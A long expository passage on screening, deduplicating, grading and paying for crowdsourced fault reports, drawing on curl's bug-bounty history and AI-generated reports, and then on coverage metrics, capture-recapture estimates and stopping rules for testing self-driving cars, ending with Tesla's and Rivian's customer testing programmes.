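On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported to the curl team that a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already freed, and might then run its own code on the victim's computer. According to Stenberg, the team confirmed the fault within hours. It released a fix on 14 October. Tong's report passed every check, but a true report from someone else could easily have failed one.

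### Screening reporters and their reports

curl takes confidential reports through HackerOne, where a reporter needs an account. Some projects also require a good record. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, received more than 30 reports in about a month around the end of 2025, many of them poor. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) announced that reporters would need a Signal score of at least 1.0, which depends on how their earlier reports turned out. Since 19 February 2026, newcomers without a score have had to contact the project's security staff through a chat service instead.

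This rule mainly turns away first-time reporters. The chat route helps those who find it, but some reporters will probably give up. Stenberg says most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never sent it one before, although they may have a score from elsewhere. A cyclist who sees a self-driving car misbehave almost certainly has no score at all.

Staff then check whether the report contains enough detail to investigate. Stenberg asks for a short opening paragraph in the reporter's own words, the affected version and a *reproducer*, a script that triggers the fault. Tong supplied a complete software environment for reproducing the fault. A motorist can't supply a reproducer for a near miss, so a form that strictly required one would exclude many true reports. D-RISK's four questions were much easier to answer, but staff had to work out the speeds and distances themselves.

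### Finding duplicates

The next check is whether someone has already reported the fault. In earlier research on commercial app testing, an average of 82% of reports duplicated others, and finding the duplicates among 500 reports took a tester almost a working day. *Quest for the Golden Approach* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared ten automatic methods for detecting duplicates.

To evaluate methods for finding duplicate reports, researchers used 59,289 reports from 414 projects on Baidu's crowdsourced testing platform. Test engineers had already marked which reports described the same fault. The researchers trained the methods on 300 projects and tested them on the other 114. For each report, a method ranked the other reports in the project by similarity, and the result counted as a hit if at least one real duplicate was among the top suggestions.

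ML-REP and DL-BiMPM did best. ML-REP compares the words in two reports, giving rare words more weight, and checks whether the reports concern the same task and have the same priority. DL-BiMPM uses a neural network to compare the reports' descriptions.

| | ML-REP | DL-BiMPM |
|---|---|---|
| Real duplicate in first place (median project) | 74% | 73% |
| Real duplicate in the top five (median project) | 93% | 91% |
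| Training time with 300 projects | 35 minutes | 25 hours |

ML-REP did about as well with 50 training projects as with 300, while DL-BiMPM was among the weaker methods with only 20. A method like ML-REP is therefore a better starting point for a new scheme with few past reports. Current language models may do better than either, but the comparison predates them.

The methods worked poorly on projects where people described the same fault in different words, or different faults in similar words. Road stories could easily cause both problems. "A loose wheel rolled towards me" and "a runaway tyre came down the hill" may describe the same hazard. "A wheelchair user came out from the pavement" and "a wheelchair user came out from behind a van" share most of their words but need different tests, because the van blocks the car's view.

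The hit rates also don't show how often a method would wrongly mark a new fault as a duplicate. For a safety-critical system this is the worse mistake, since missing a duplicate only wastes time. Software should therefore suggest matches and leave the decision to a person. Staff should link duplicates instead of deleting them, because the second report may contain details, such as speed or weather, that the first left out.

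### Do pairs file better reports?

Another way to reduce bad reports is to have testers check each other's work before they submit it. Alyahya (2022), in *Collaborative Crowdsourced Software Testing*, tried this with 75 final-year students at King Saud University in Saudi Arabia. Twenty-five worked alone and 50 worked in pairs, mostly over Zoom, with each pair submitting a joint report. Everyone had two hours to test a simple text editor containing 44 planted defects.

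To compare equal amounts of labour, Alyahya combined the reports of each of the 300 possible pairs of solo testers. Alyahya and an experienced outside tester judged all 687 submitted defects and initially disagreed on nine.

| Average for two testers | Working separately | Working together |
|---|---|---|
| Different valid defects | 14.81 | 14.48 |
| False defects | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| Duplicates | 5.91 | 0 |
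| Valid defects that needed two conditions to appear | 2.68 | 3.20 |
| Valid defects that needed three or more | 0.92 | 1.16 |

The pairs found about as many defects and reported 58% fewer false ones. Alyahya also reports an 86% reduction in invalid reports, but that figure includes duplicates. Two people who write one report can't duplicate each other, but a crowd of 25 pairs would still produce many duplicates.

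The evidence that pairs find harder defects is weak. For defects that needed three or more conditions, the 95% confidence interval was 0.62–1.70 for people working together and 0.81–1.03 for people working separately, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The interval for people working separately is also too narrow, because all 300 combinations reuse the same 25 people. Most of the students in the pairs already knew each other, unlike strangers recruited through an open call.

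Paired testers can also reject real faults. If one tester sees something odd and the other talks them out of reporting it, nobody outside the pair hears about it. Alyahya's figures can't show how often this happened.

### Reproducing a failure and grading its severity

Staff next try to reproduce the failure. This step filters out most invented faults, but it can also filter out real ones that depend on timing, a worn sensor or the angle of the sun. Staff can check a vehicle's recorded data for the event before rejecting the report. If they find nothing, they should mark the report as unconfirmed, so a second report of the same event can reopen it.

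The curl team grades each new fault's severity as low, medium, high or critical by comparing it with faults it has graded before. It graded Tong's fault high instead of critical because an attack would need an upload of roughly the right size, a particular pattern of memory use and several other conditions. An attempted attack would most likely cause a crash.

A reporter who disagrees with a decision can appeal. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, reproduces a ruling by MITRE, which settles disputes over entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE agreed with the curl project that a fault was an ordinary bug, because an attacker would already need privileged access to the computer. An outside appeal is particularly useful when the project that grades a fault must also pay to repair it.

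Many new reports to the curl team involve strange combinations of options that no real user is likely to choose, and the team increasingly treats these as bugs, not vulnerabilities. This is reasonable for a download tool, but in a car an unlikely combination may be the edge case that the crowd was recruited to find. A brake fault that appears once in 10 million hours would occur about once every 100 days across 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day. A carmaker should therefore record how bad the harm could be separately from the exposure, so that a potentially fatal fault isn't overlooked because its exposure is low.

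### What payment encourages

Tong's report earned no reward from curl, which had stopped paying in January. From 2019 until then, curl's reward scheme had paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. By that measure it was good value, but the figure excludes the time staff spent on bad reports.

A fixed reward for each valid report encourages people to look for easy faults. Suppose a scheme pays $50 per fault, and an easy fault takes half an hour to find while a hard one takes five hours. Someone looking for easy faults earns $100 an hour, compared with $10 for hard ones. Paying more for serious faults corrects this but encourages people to exaggerate severity. LWN quotes Stenberg as saying that the hope of a large reward is "why every report is labeled critical."

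Fixed rewards also encourage guessing if senders lose nothing by submitting a bad report. When the database company Turso closed its scheme in May 2026, it complained that a bad report took perhaps a minute to generate and hours to check, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry*. At those rates, if one generated report in 100 wins $500, the sender makes an average of $5 per minute, while staff may spend more than 100 hours finding the valid one.

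The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded curl's rewards, guarded against some of this by paying only after a project had fixed the fault and published a warning (HackerOne, 2026). It gave 80% of the money to the finder and 20% to the project. However, only the first reporter could be paid, which rewarded a quick, thin report over a careful one that arrived a day later. HackerOne, which ran the bounty, stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026 because AI was helping people find faults faster than projects could repair them.

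None of these cases compares two payment schemes on the same software, so they don't measure how much the payment rules matter. Paid players in the DARPA games did about as well as volunteers, but a program scored their solutions, so bad work didn't take up much of anyone's time. Safety Pool's credits for unique scenarios are another way to discourage people from submitting in bulk.

### Machine-written reports

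Language models have made convincing but false reports easy to produce. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions to curl were "AI slop" and that only about 5% reported real vulnerabilities, down from more than 15% in earlier years. If each report takes two hours to check, that drop raises the checking time per real vulnerability from about 13 hours to 40.

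Stenberg tried several remedies. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned people could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped a little. Stenberg also considered charging a fee for each report but decided it would put off some people with real findings. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the project finally ended its rewards because, in its policy's words, they gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'".

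AI could already produce useful reports in 2025 when skilled people ran it. That autumn, curl's developers worked through 809 possible faults from two AI tools, and about 15% were real problems, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. A ban on all AI-assisted reports would have rejected more than 100 reports of real problems.

By April 2026 slop was no longer a problem for curl. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all involved AI, and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities (*High-Quality Chaos* (2026)). *AI Bug Bounty in 2026* attributes the improvement to the end of rewards, but AI tools had also got better. The tools probably explain much of the change, because maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

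In HackerOne's wider figures, which the same article cites, submissions rose by 76% in the year to March 2026 while the share of real vulnerabilities stayed at 25%, so real findings also rose by 76%. For every 100 reports with 25 real vulnerabilities a year earlier, there were now 176 reports with 44. The article is therefore wrong to conclude that the increase was "almost entirely noise".

The main difficulty at curl is now the number of true but minor reports. In November 2026, Anthropic's automatic scanner sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs and one was completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have created the weakness it described.

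The curl team stopped accepting reports for all of July 2026 to recover. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. A carmaker could hardly stop accepting reports of brake failures for a month. Since 26 October, curl has also handled faults of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders can help assess them, which gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

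Companies now offer AI filters for incoming reports. HackerOne launched one in 2025 and has since added "agentic validation", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Mozilla's Firefox reviewers did not use AI to filter reports in 2025 because they thought it would be hard to avoid rejecting real bugs (*AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*). Less than 10% of their monthly reports were invalid, which made it easier to do without a filter.

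There seem to be no public figures on how many real faults these filters reject. A project can estimate this by having experts recheck a random sample of rejected reports. If two out of 100 sampled reports describe real faults, a full set of 2,000 probably contains around 40. The estimate is rough, but even one dangerous fault in the sample would justify changing the filter.

### People as the test oracle

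Crowds can also judge a system's behaviour, and these judgements need checking too. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, compared people's judgements with a common automatic rule, which fails a car if it leaves its lane. This rule can miss unsafe driving; in one of their examples, a simulated car drove through a red light and passed because it stayed in its lane.

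Fifty people used a system called SDC-Alabaster to watch simulated drives on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset. With the headset, they saw the car from outside and then from the driver's seat. They watched drives with and without obstacles in two simulators and rated each drive from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In one simulator, they could also control the car's speed with a keyboard while the software steered.

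People generally rated the drives that passed the lane rule as safer than those that failed. Obstacles made failed drives seem much less safe, but made no significant difference to drives that passed. The lane rule doesn't capture this effect, because it counts leaving the road as the same failure with or without obstacles. The headset made no significant difference (p = 0.16), so a project may not need one for this kind of rating.

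Participants felt safer when they could control the speed (p = 0.013), even though the software still steered and could still crash the car. One participant felt safer with some control but noted that the car still ended up off the road. Perceived safety can therefore depend on something other than how well the software drives.

These results are less certain than the p-values suggest. Each person gave at least 14 safety ratings, but the statistical test treats ratings as independent. Most participants also had an academic computer science background, and the rated drives used only two generated road layouts.

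D-RISK surveyed many more people but showed them much less, using only three pairs of video simulations. In each pair, one clip reconstructed a human driver's response from British traffic-camera data, and the other showed an automated response to the same situation. Viewers rated both clips blind, scoring safety from 0 (dangerous) to 10 (safe) and predictability on a similar scale.

| Scenario | Safety: automated | Safety: human | Predictability: automated | Predictability: human | People rating safety |
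|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden stop | 4.78 | 2.24 | 4.82 | 3.88 | 299 |
| Overtaking a bicycle | 5.03 | 2.62 | 4.80 | 4.69 | 341 |
| Turning right | 5.68 | 3.20 | 5.96 | 4.40 | 359 |

Viewers clearly preferred the automated responses to the human ones, but rated even the automated responses close to the middle of the scale. They also couldn't tell the two apart. When they rated how human each response seemed, the averages for the sudden stop were 6.46 for the automated car and 6.45 for the human.

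The ratings don't show that automated cars drive more safely than people. Each scenario had only one human response, and D-RISK doesn't explain how it chose them. If it picked near misses, which would make sense for a project about edge cases, the automated car was compared with unusually bad driving. The report also gives no distances or braking times for the clips, so readers can't check whether the ratings matched the physical danger. Averages can hide disagreement, since a score of 5 could mean that everyone was unsure or that half the viewers felt very unsafe and half felt safe.

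### Looking safe and being safe

A car can look safe in a video while having very little margin. Suppose the car in the wheelchair scenario is travelling at 40 km/h and takes a second to start braking. On a dry road it stops about 5 m before the wheelchair's path, and most viewers would probably be satisfied. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it is still travelling at about 13 km/h when it reaches that path. Viewers can't see this from the dry-road clip, but an engineer who measures the delay can calculate it.

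People may also judge a safe manoeuvre to be dangerous. A car that reacts in a tenth of a second can brake later than a human driver and still stop in time, but passengers may find this frightening. Their fear is a good reason to make the car brake earlier, but it isn't evidence that the car would have crashed.

Public judgement is the right measure when the question is about people's own reactions. Only passengers can say whether a ride is comfortable. Pedestrians can show whether a car is predictable, but it may be better to test this with a video than to ask them for a rating. A project could stop the video just before the car slows down or drives on, and ask whether it will give way. If 30 out of 100 people expect the car to stop and it doesn't, the project has found a danger, because some of those people might have stepped into the road. The panel should include wheelchair users, children's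 carers and others who have to cross in front of such cars.

Engineers must use physical measurements to determine whether the car hit anything, how close it came, whether it could have stopped and whether it obeyed a red light. When a car passes these tests, a poor public rating can still give engineers a reason to look for a missing rule. A car that fails a physical test should not pass, even if the public rates it well.

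## How much has a crowd covered, and when can it stop?

After checking a crowd's reports, staff must decide whether to pay for more. Coverage and the share of the system's faults already found might help them decide. A project can calculate coverage exactly because it chose the set of situations to cover, but it can only estimate the share of faults found because nobody knows how many the system contains. For the same reason, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, reject the number of failures found as a measure of coverage.

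### A grid of road situations

A simple way to define the set is to pick some attributes of a road situation and list the values each can take. The attributes and values below are only examples.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Other road user | Car, truck, cyclist, wheelchair user |
| What the road user does | Crosses, cuts in, comes head-on, stops |
| Road | Motorway, town street, country lane, junction |
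| Light | Daylight, low sun, street lamps, darkness |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow |
| What hides the road user | Nothing, a parked van, a bend, a hill |

Six attributes with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, but covering every pair of values takes far fewer scenarios. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six attributes, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 240 pairs. Each scenario contains 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen scenarios can cover all 240. Mathematicians call such a set a covering array. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives an example in which six tests cover every pair for ten two-valued attributes, which have 1,024 combinations.

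Without such a plan, even thousands of tests can leave gaps. According to *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft left about 6% of the pairs untested.

Covering each value is much easier than covering each pair of values, and it means much less. Four scenarios can cover all 24 values in the grid but only 60 of the 240 pairs. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage for each of three parameters after more than 1,000 simulated scenarios. The parameters had seven, eight and nine ranges of values, so nine scenarios could have produced the same result while covering only nine of the 504 combinations. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a weighted average of single-value and pair coverage. With equal weights, the four scenarios would score 62.5% despite missing three quarters of the pairs.

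Covering every pair isn't always enough either. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from NIST, the US national measurement laboratory, describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that resulted from four factors together: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. The grid has 3,840 four-way combinations, and 20 scenarios can contain at most 300 of them, or 8%. NIST recommends covering all combinations of five to seven factors, because research has found that nearly all failures involve six or fewer. A simulator could run all 4,096 scenarios in this small grid, but a realistic grid would have many more attributes.

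### Placing crowd reports on the grid

D-RISK's story about the man in the electric wheelchair gives only two of the six attributes, the road user and what he did, so it fills in one pair of values. A complete report would fill in 15. Two short follow-up questions could have brought the story to four attributes and six pairs, which is a larger gain than several new stories as brief as this one would provide.

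Staff should leave unknown values blank. If they enter "daylight" and "dry" whenever a story doesn't mention the light or weather, the grid will overstate how often people reported ordinary conditions. They should also record reported pairs separately from tested pairs, because only tests count towards coverage.

Many reports will fall in the same few places. The formula that de Gelder and colleagues use for recorded driving prevents these from inflating the score. It sets a target number of examples, n, for each place in the grid and ignores any beyond that:

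coverage = sum of min(n, number of examples) / (n × number of places)

If the target is ten reports for each situation, reports beyond the tenth don't count toward coverage. A crowd that submits 500 reports of cyclists in the rain and three of wheelchair users in the dark has therefore met the target for the first situation but is still seven reports short for the second.

A project can use gaps in coverage to decide whom to ask next. If nobody has reported a wheelchair user in the dark, the project could ask a wheelchair users' group about journeys at night instead of repeating a general advert. De Gelder and colleagues similarly suggest collecting more driving data where coverage is low.

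A gap can also mean that a combination is very rare or impossible. For instance, cars seldom cut in on a single-lane road. Engineers have to remove impossible combinations because coverage could otherwise never reach 100%, but they should do so cautiously. For example, they might remove wheelchair users on motorways because the law bans them there, even though a motorist may have met one.

### When the decisive attribute is missing

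The grid has no attribute for a truck's colour. If every truck in the simulator is red, a team can run all 4,096 combinations, report 100% coverage and never test a white truck against a bright sky. Adding colour as a seventh attribute with four values raises the number of combinations to 16,384, and the same tests now cover 25% of them.

De Gelder and colleagues' own experiment shows how much the result depends on the list. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios from drone videos of German motorways, sorted them into ten categories, such as a car cutting in, and checked them for 18 tags, such as a truck nearby or a vehicle on the left. Each tag appeared at least ten times in every category, so coverage was 100% for a target of ten. But none of the tags concerned weather, light or pedestrians. A second measure, the share of moments in the recordings that belonged to any category, was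 about 75%. Adding one broad category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would have raised it to 100%.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed list of tags can't reveal an unknown kind of scenario. The paper instead uses a neural network to group recorded traffic by similarity, then calculates how much data a developer needs before a new category of a given frequency would probably have appeared. For example, if a category makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, a developer needs about 30,000 random scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But someone has to choose the frequency, and crowd reports aren't a random sample of traffic. The network also received only the vehicles' positions and speeds, so it couldn't have discovered that colour matters.

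Statistics can at least help engineers choose among attributes they already record. In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022), Neelofar and Aleti analysed 28,946 simulated scenarios, 12,930 of them unsafe, to find which of 61 features best separated safe from unsafe outcomes. In *Towards Reliable AI* (2024), they measured how widely a set of tests varied in such features. This measure correlated strongly with the number of bugs the tests found, while the other measures of variety they tried correlated weakly, inconsistently or not at all. Automatic scenario generation doesn't solve the problem of missing attributes either, since *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found no automated approach that models the real world completely.

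The most useful crowd reports may therefore be those that don't fit the grid, such as a report of a loose wheel, which isn't among the four road users. Staff should record how often they have to add an attribute or value to fit a report. If they had to do so for five of the last 100 reports, the grid is still incomplete. If they never had to, the grid may be complete, or the crowd may have missed the same things as the engineers.

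### Estimating the number of faults from overlap

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Capture-recapture applies this idea to faults. Suppose group A finds 40 faults in a system, and group B, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 are also on A's list. B has found 12 of A's 40 faults, or 30%. If B has also found 30% of all the faults in the system, its 30 faults imply a total of 100:

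total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the groups have found 58 different faults, so about 42 should remain.

The estimate depends heavily on how well staff match duplicates. If they overlook four of the 12 shared faults, it rises to 150. If they instead wrongly count three extra faults as shared, it falls to 80.

A more serious problem is that some faults are much harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 50 easy faults, which each group finds with probability 0.8, and 50 hard ones, which each group finds with probability 0.05. On average, the groups will find these numbers:

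| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in the system | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each group | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| Found by both | 32 | 0.125 | 32.125 |
| Found by at least one | 48 | 4.875 | 52.875 |

The formula gives a total of 42.5 × 42.5 / 32.125, or about 56 faults. The groups have found only 53% of the faults, but this estimate implies that they have found 94%. It also implies that about three faults remain, when 47 do, and 45 of those are hard to find.

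A large number of duplicate reports is therefore weak evidence that a search is nearly complete. In *Cutting Away the Confusion From Crowdtesting* (2018), an average of 82% of the app testers' reports were duplicates. The testers may have found nearly every fault, or they may all have found the same easy ones.

The estimate can also be far too high. If the faults that are hard for group A to find are easy for group B, and vice versa, both groups will find only four of the same faults on average, and the formula will estimate a total of about 452. The search will then look 18% complete when the groups have actually found 81% of the faults. Recruiting outsiders with different blind spots is a good way to find more faults, but it may make this estimate worse.

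In theory, estimating easy and hard faults separately would remove the error. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 for easy faults and 2.5 × 2.5 / 0.125 = 50 for hard ones. But nobody knows in advance which undiscovered faults are hard. The two groups also have an 88% chance of finding no hard fault in common, in which case the formula divides by zero.

More elaborate estimators allow for differences between faults or between testers. One of them, from the statistician Anne Chao, uses the number of faults seen once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

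total = faults found + f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard faults, this gives about 60, only slightly better than 56. Such estimators are hard to check on real software because nobody knows the true total for a large program. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, planned to test 12 of them on a related problem, estimating how much of a program automated tests can reach. They proposed generating artificial programs for which the answer is known. For real programs, they would check whether an estimate stays about the same when they group the test data into longer or shorter periods. A crowdsourced project could run a similar check by grouping its reports into batches of different sizes. A large change would suggest that the estimate is unreliable, but a stable estimate could still be wrong.

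### The chance of meeting something new

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, argue that a developer should care more about how often users will encounter the remaining defects than about how many remain. They use a method that Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing, which divides the number of defects that users encountered exactly once by the total number of encounters. If users of a test version encountered defects 1,000 times, and 20 defects appeared only once, the next encounter has roughly a 2% chance of involving a defect nobody has seen.

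This estimate is slightly too high on average, which is safer than being too low. But in a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, it was below the true figure in 47% of samples.

The method also needs a record of every encounter by ordinary users. D-RISK's library can't provide one because the project kept only unique cases. When every case appears only once, the formula gives 100% whatever the size of the collection. Capture-recapture fails for the same reason, so a project that wants to use either method has to keep its duplicates. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the conditions in which a machine-learning system works, but its result depends on how the developer divides up those conditions, so a missing attribute can make the result misleading here too.

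### When to close a crowdtesting task

Two 2018 studies tested stopping rules on the same 218 tasks and 46,434 reports from one of China's largest crowdtesting platforms. The average task had 213 reports and 26 different bugs. Managers usually closed a task after a fixed time, such as five days, or a fixed number of testers, such as 400, and they described these decisions as largely guesswork.

The first study, *Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), replayed each task's reports in order and recorded when each of eight rules would have closed the task. The trend rule closes a task after a set number of consecutive reports without a new bug, and 18 to 21 worked best. Two other rules use the rate at which new bugs arrive. One fits a standard curve with a single peak, and the other looks for a sharp bend. The remaining five estimate the total number of bugs by capture-recapture and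 close the task when that estimate equals the number already found.

| Closing rule | Bugs found (median) | Cost saved (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 91.3% | 49.4% |
| Peak in new bugs | 91.9% | 54.0% |
| Bend in the curve | 93.4% | 50.3% |
| Capture-recapture, simplest version | 92.6% | 47.5% |
| Capture-recapture, bugs and testers differ | 91.9% | 41.4% |
| Capture-recapture, bugs differ (Chao) | 90.0% | 40.7% |
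| Capture-recapture, bugs differ (jackknife) | 95.6% | 6.5% |
| Capture-recapture, testers differ (Chao) | 50.0% | 66.7% |

In the table, the peak and bend rules look slightly better than the trend rule, but their results varied much more from task to task, so Wang and colleagues preferred the trend rule. The three capture-recapture versions with the best record in ordinary software inspection (the last three in the table) did poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest these versions suit a fixed group of inspectors better than a crowd whose members come and go.

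The simplest version of capture-recapture, which compares the latest batch of eight reports with all the earlier ones, did almost as well as the trend rule, perhaps because the two rules are nearly the same. If the latest batch shares any bugs with the earlier reports, the estimated total equals the number already found only when the batch contains no new bugs or repeats every earlier one. The method also tended to underestimate the total, as in the example with easy and hard faults. When Wang and colleagues set it to stop at 80% of the estimated bugs, testing had found a median of only 65% of the actual bugs.

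All these percentages are shares of the bugs that testers had reported by the end of the task. Nobody knows how many bugs the apps contained, so a rule could score 100% even if the whole crowd missed some of them.

Discoveries also don't always slow down steadily. In 19 of the 218 tasks, new bugs stopped arriving for a while and then rose sharply, and all eight rules tended to close these tasks too early. A run of 20 reports without a new bug is weak evidence that no more will arrive, because such a run would still occur 36% of the time if each report had a 5% chance of revealing a new bug.

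### Forecasting the next bugs

In the second study, *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), Wang, Yang and colleagues introduced iSENSE, a system that combines repeated sampling with forecasting. They published it as *iSENSE* in 2019. As reports arrive, iSENSE groups them into batches of eight and keeps a table of which bugs appear in each batch. After each batch, it makes a new capture-recapture estimate that allows for differences among bugs and among testers.

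In the paper's example, six batches contain 12 different bugs. Counting each bug once per batch gives 22 sightings. Seven bugs appear in only one batch, and the other 15 sightings are of bugs found in several. If all bugs were equally easy to find, this would suggest that testers had found 15/22, or 68%, of them, which puts the total at 17.6. But one bug appears in five batches and many appear in only one, so they aren't equally easy to find. The formula adds 6.4 to account for this, bringing the estimated total to 24, twice the number found so far.

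iSENSE closes a task when the number found reaches the manager's target and the estimate hasn't changed for two batches. With a target of 100%, it found a median of 100% of the bugs that testers ever reported and saved 30% of the cost. With a target of 80%, it found 89% and saved 53%. These results are similar to the trend rule's, so the better choice depends on how much a missed bug costs.

The forecasting part uses ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its recent values and errors, to estimate how many more reports a task needs to reach its next target. In one example, a task needed about 14 more reports to reach 90%, and a manager with little money left could reasonably close it. But in the first half of a task, these forecasts were no better than using the typical number of reports from the platform's other tasks.

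*iSENSE2.0*, by Wang, Menzies and colleagues, describes a later version that marks duplicate reports automatically, whereas the original iSENSE needs people to mark them. This version also adds a coverage check to make its closing decisions more stable. On 306 tasks with 56,920 reports, the median result was again 100% of the reported bugs at 30% lower cost, with no significant difference from the original. The researchers also estimated that 32% of spending on the platform's tasks had been wasted.

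### Why dangerous faults need another rule

Stopping at 91% of the bugs can be reasonable for an app. In an average task, it misses about two of the 26 reported bugs and saves about 1,470 yuan, or $245 at the exchange rate used in the first study. If a missed bug freezes the screen, the developer can fix it in the next update. The same saving would not justify missing a bug that could disable a car's brakes. Both 2018 studies count every bug equally, so their results don't show whether the missed 9% were trivial or severe.

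The curve of new discoveries may also flatten in much the same way whether or not the system contains a rare fault. If a failure occurs once in 10 million hours and a crowd tests for 10,000 hours, there is about a 0.1% chance that anyone will encounter it.

A stopping rule can still help a project decide where to spend its money. When one group stops finding anything new, the project could close that paid task and try people from another recruitment channel, or ask about an empty part of the grid. If the new people quickly find a severe fault, the earlier group probably stopped finding new ones because of its own limits.

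The project could also plant dangerous, hard-to-find faults in a simulated version of the system. If testers find 19 of 20 easy planted faults but only one of 20 hard ones, a long run without new reports is weak evidence that few hard ones remain. Engineers can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of, so the project should keep an unpaid reporting channel open after paid testing ends and investigate any report of a potentially fatal fault, even if the stopping rule closed the task months earlier.

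## What happens when customers test driving software on public roads?

When a carmaker lets customers try unfinished driving software on public roads, a failure can injure the driver, the passengers and people outside the car. The driver has agreed to the test, but a cyclist in the next lane hasn't and usually can't tell it is happening. In return, the carmaker sees how its actual product behaves in real traffic, including perception and timing faults that a story or a simulator would leave out.

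Tesla has worked this way since 2020. Rivian, another American maker of electric cars, is about to start.

### How Tesla's programme works

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes along a route while the driver watches. Tesla picked a small group of owners as its first testers. *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving* describes how Tesla let more owners apply in 2021 but used an algorithm to score whether they drove safely enough. The score covered collision warnings, hard braking, sharp turns and following too closely. It also included how often Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, shut off because the driver ignored its warnings.

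Tesla dropped the score in late 2022 and opened the software to any North American customer who had paid for it. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), now distinguishes three ways of getting FSD (purchase, subscription and free trial), none of which depends on how well the customer drives.

FSD is a "Level 2" system, which means the driver must supervise it constantly and remains responsible for the car. The car's attention checks and alerts are meant to enforce this supervision. If the software makes a mistake, the driver is supposed to brake or take the wheel.

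The car can then send data back to Tesla. This data may include vehicle logs, video, recordings of the central display and the driver's steering and braking, judging by what NHTSA requested from Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Engineers can use the data to change the software. Tesla sends the new version to cars over the air, and the same customers become the first large group to use it.

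NHTSA estimates that about 2.9 million Teslas had been equipped with FSD at some time by October 2025. This estimate doesn't measure how many people use the software or how often. Tesla replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the software's name in 2024, so today's subscribers may not think of themselves as testers.

Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). These cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers can't correct the car's mistakes as an FSD driver can.

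### Testing and recording

A carmaker can also learn from customers without giving them anything to test. In passive recording, the car saves sensor data while the owner drives. In December 2025, Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, said the company's data policy lets it find "important and interesting events" among the cars it has sold (Fortune, 2025).

Some carmakers run new driving software in the background, where it works out what it would do but doesn't control the car. If it would have braked hard for a plastic bag and the driver rightly carried on, engineers have found a false alarm without endangering anyone. But if it would have pulled out in front of an oncoming van while the driver waited, the recording can't show whether the van would have slowed down.

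Active testing shows what happens after the new software acts, because the software controls the car, but for the same reason it can hurt people. Miles that customers drive themselves are useful for collecting scenarios, but a carmaker shouldn't count them as evidence that its software drives safely.

### Rivian's plan

Rivian is now choosing its testers much more strictly than Tesla does. Its Autonomy Early Access Program tests Point to Point, a feature that follows a whole route, including turns and merges. Anderson (2026), in *Rivian Follows Tesla And Will Use Owners To Beta Test Autonomous Driving*, reports that the first testers must live in California or Florida, own a recent model and subscribe to Rivian's existing driver assistance. Rivian also considers how safely owners drive and how much they use that assistance. Testers must use Point to Point every week, log problems as they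 occur and answer monthly surveys. They are unpaid, according to Potter in *Rivian Begins Invite-Only Rollout Of Its New Self-Driving Tech*.

The participation agreement also requires a clean driving record. In Castillo (2026), *Rivian Autonomy Early Access Invites Go Out, Terms Detailed*, a Rivian owner who runs a news site takes this to mean no record of drink-driving, reckless driving, licence suspension, major moving violations or at-fault accidents. Anyone else who drives the car has to meet the same standard. Rivian rechecks its testers every 30 days and can remove them.

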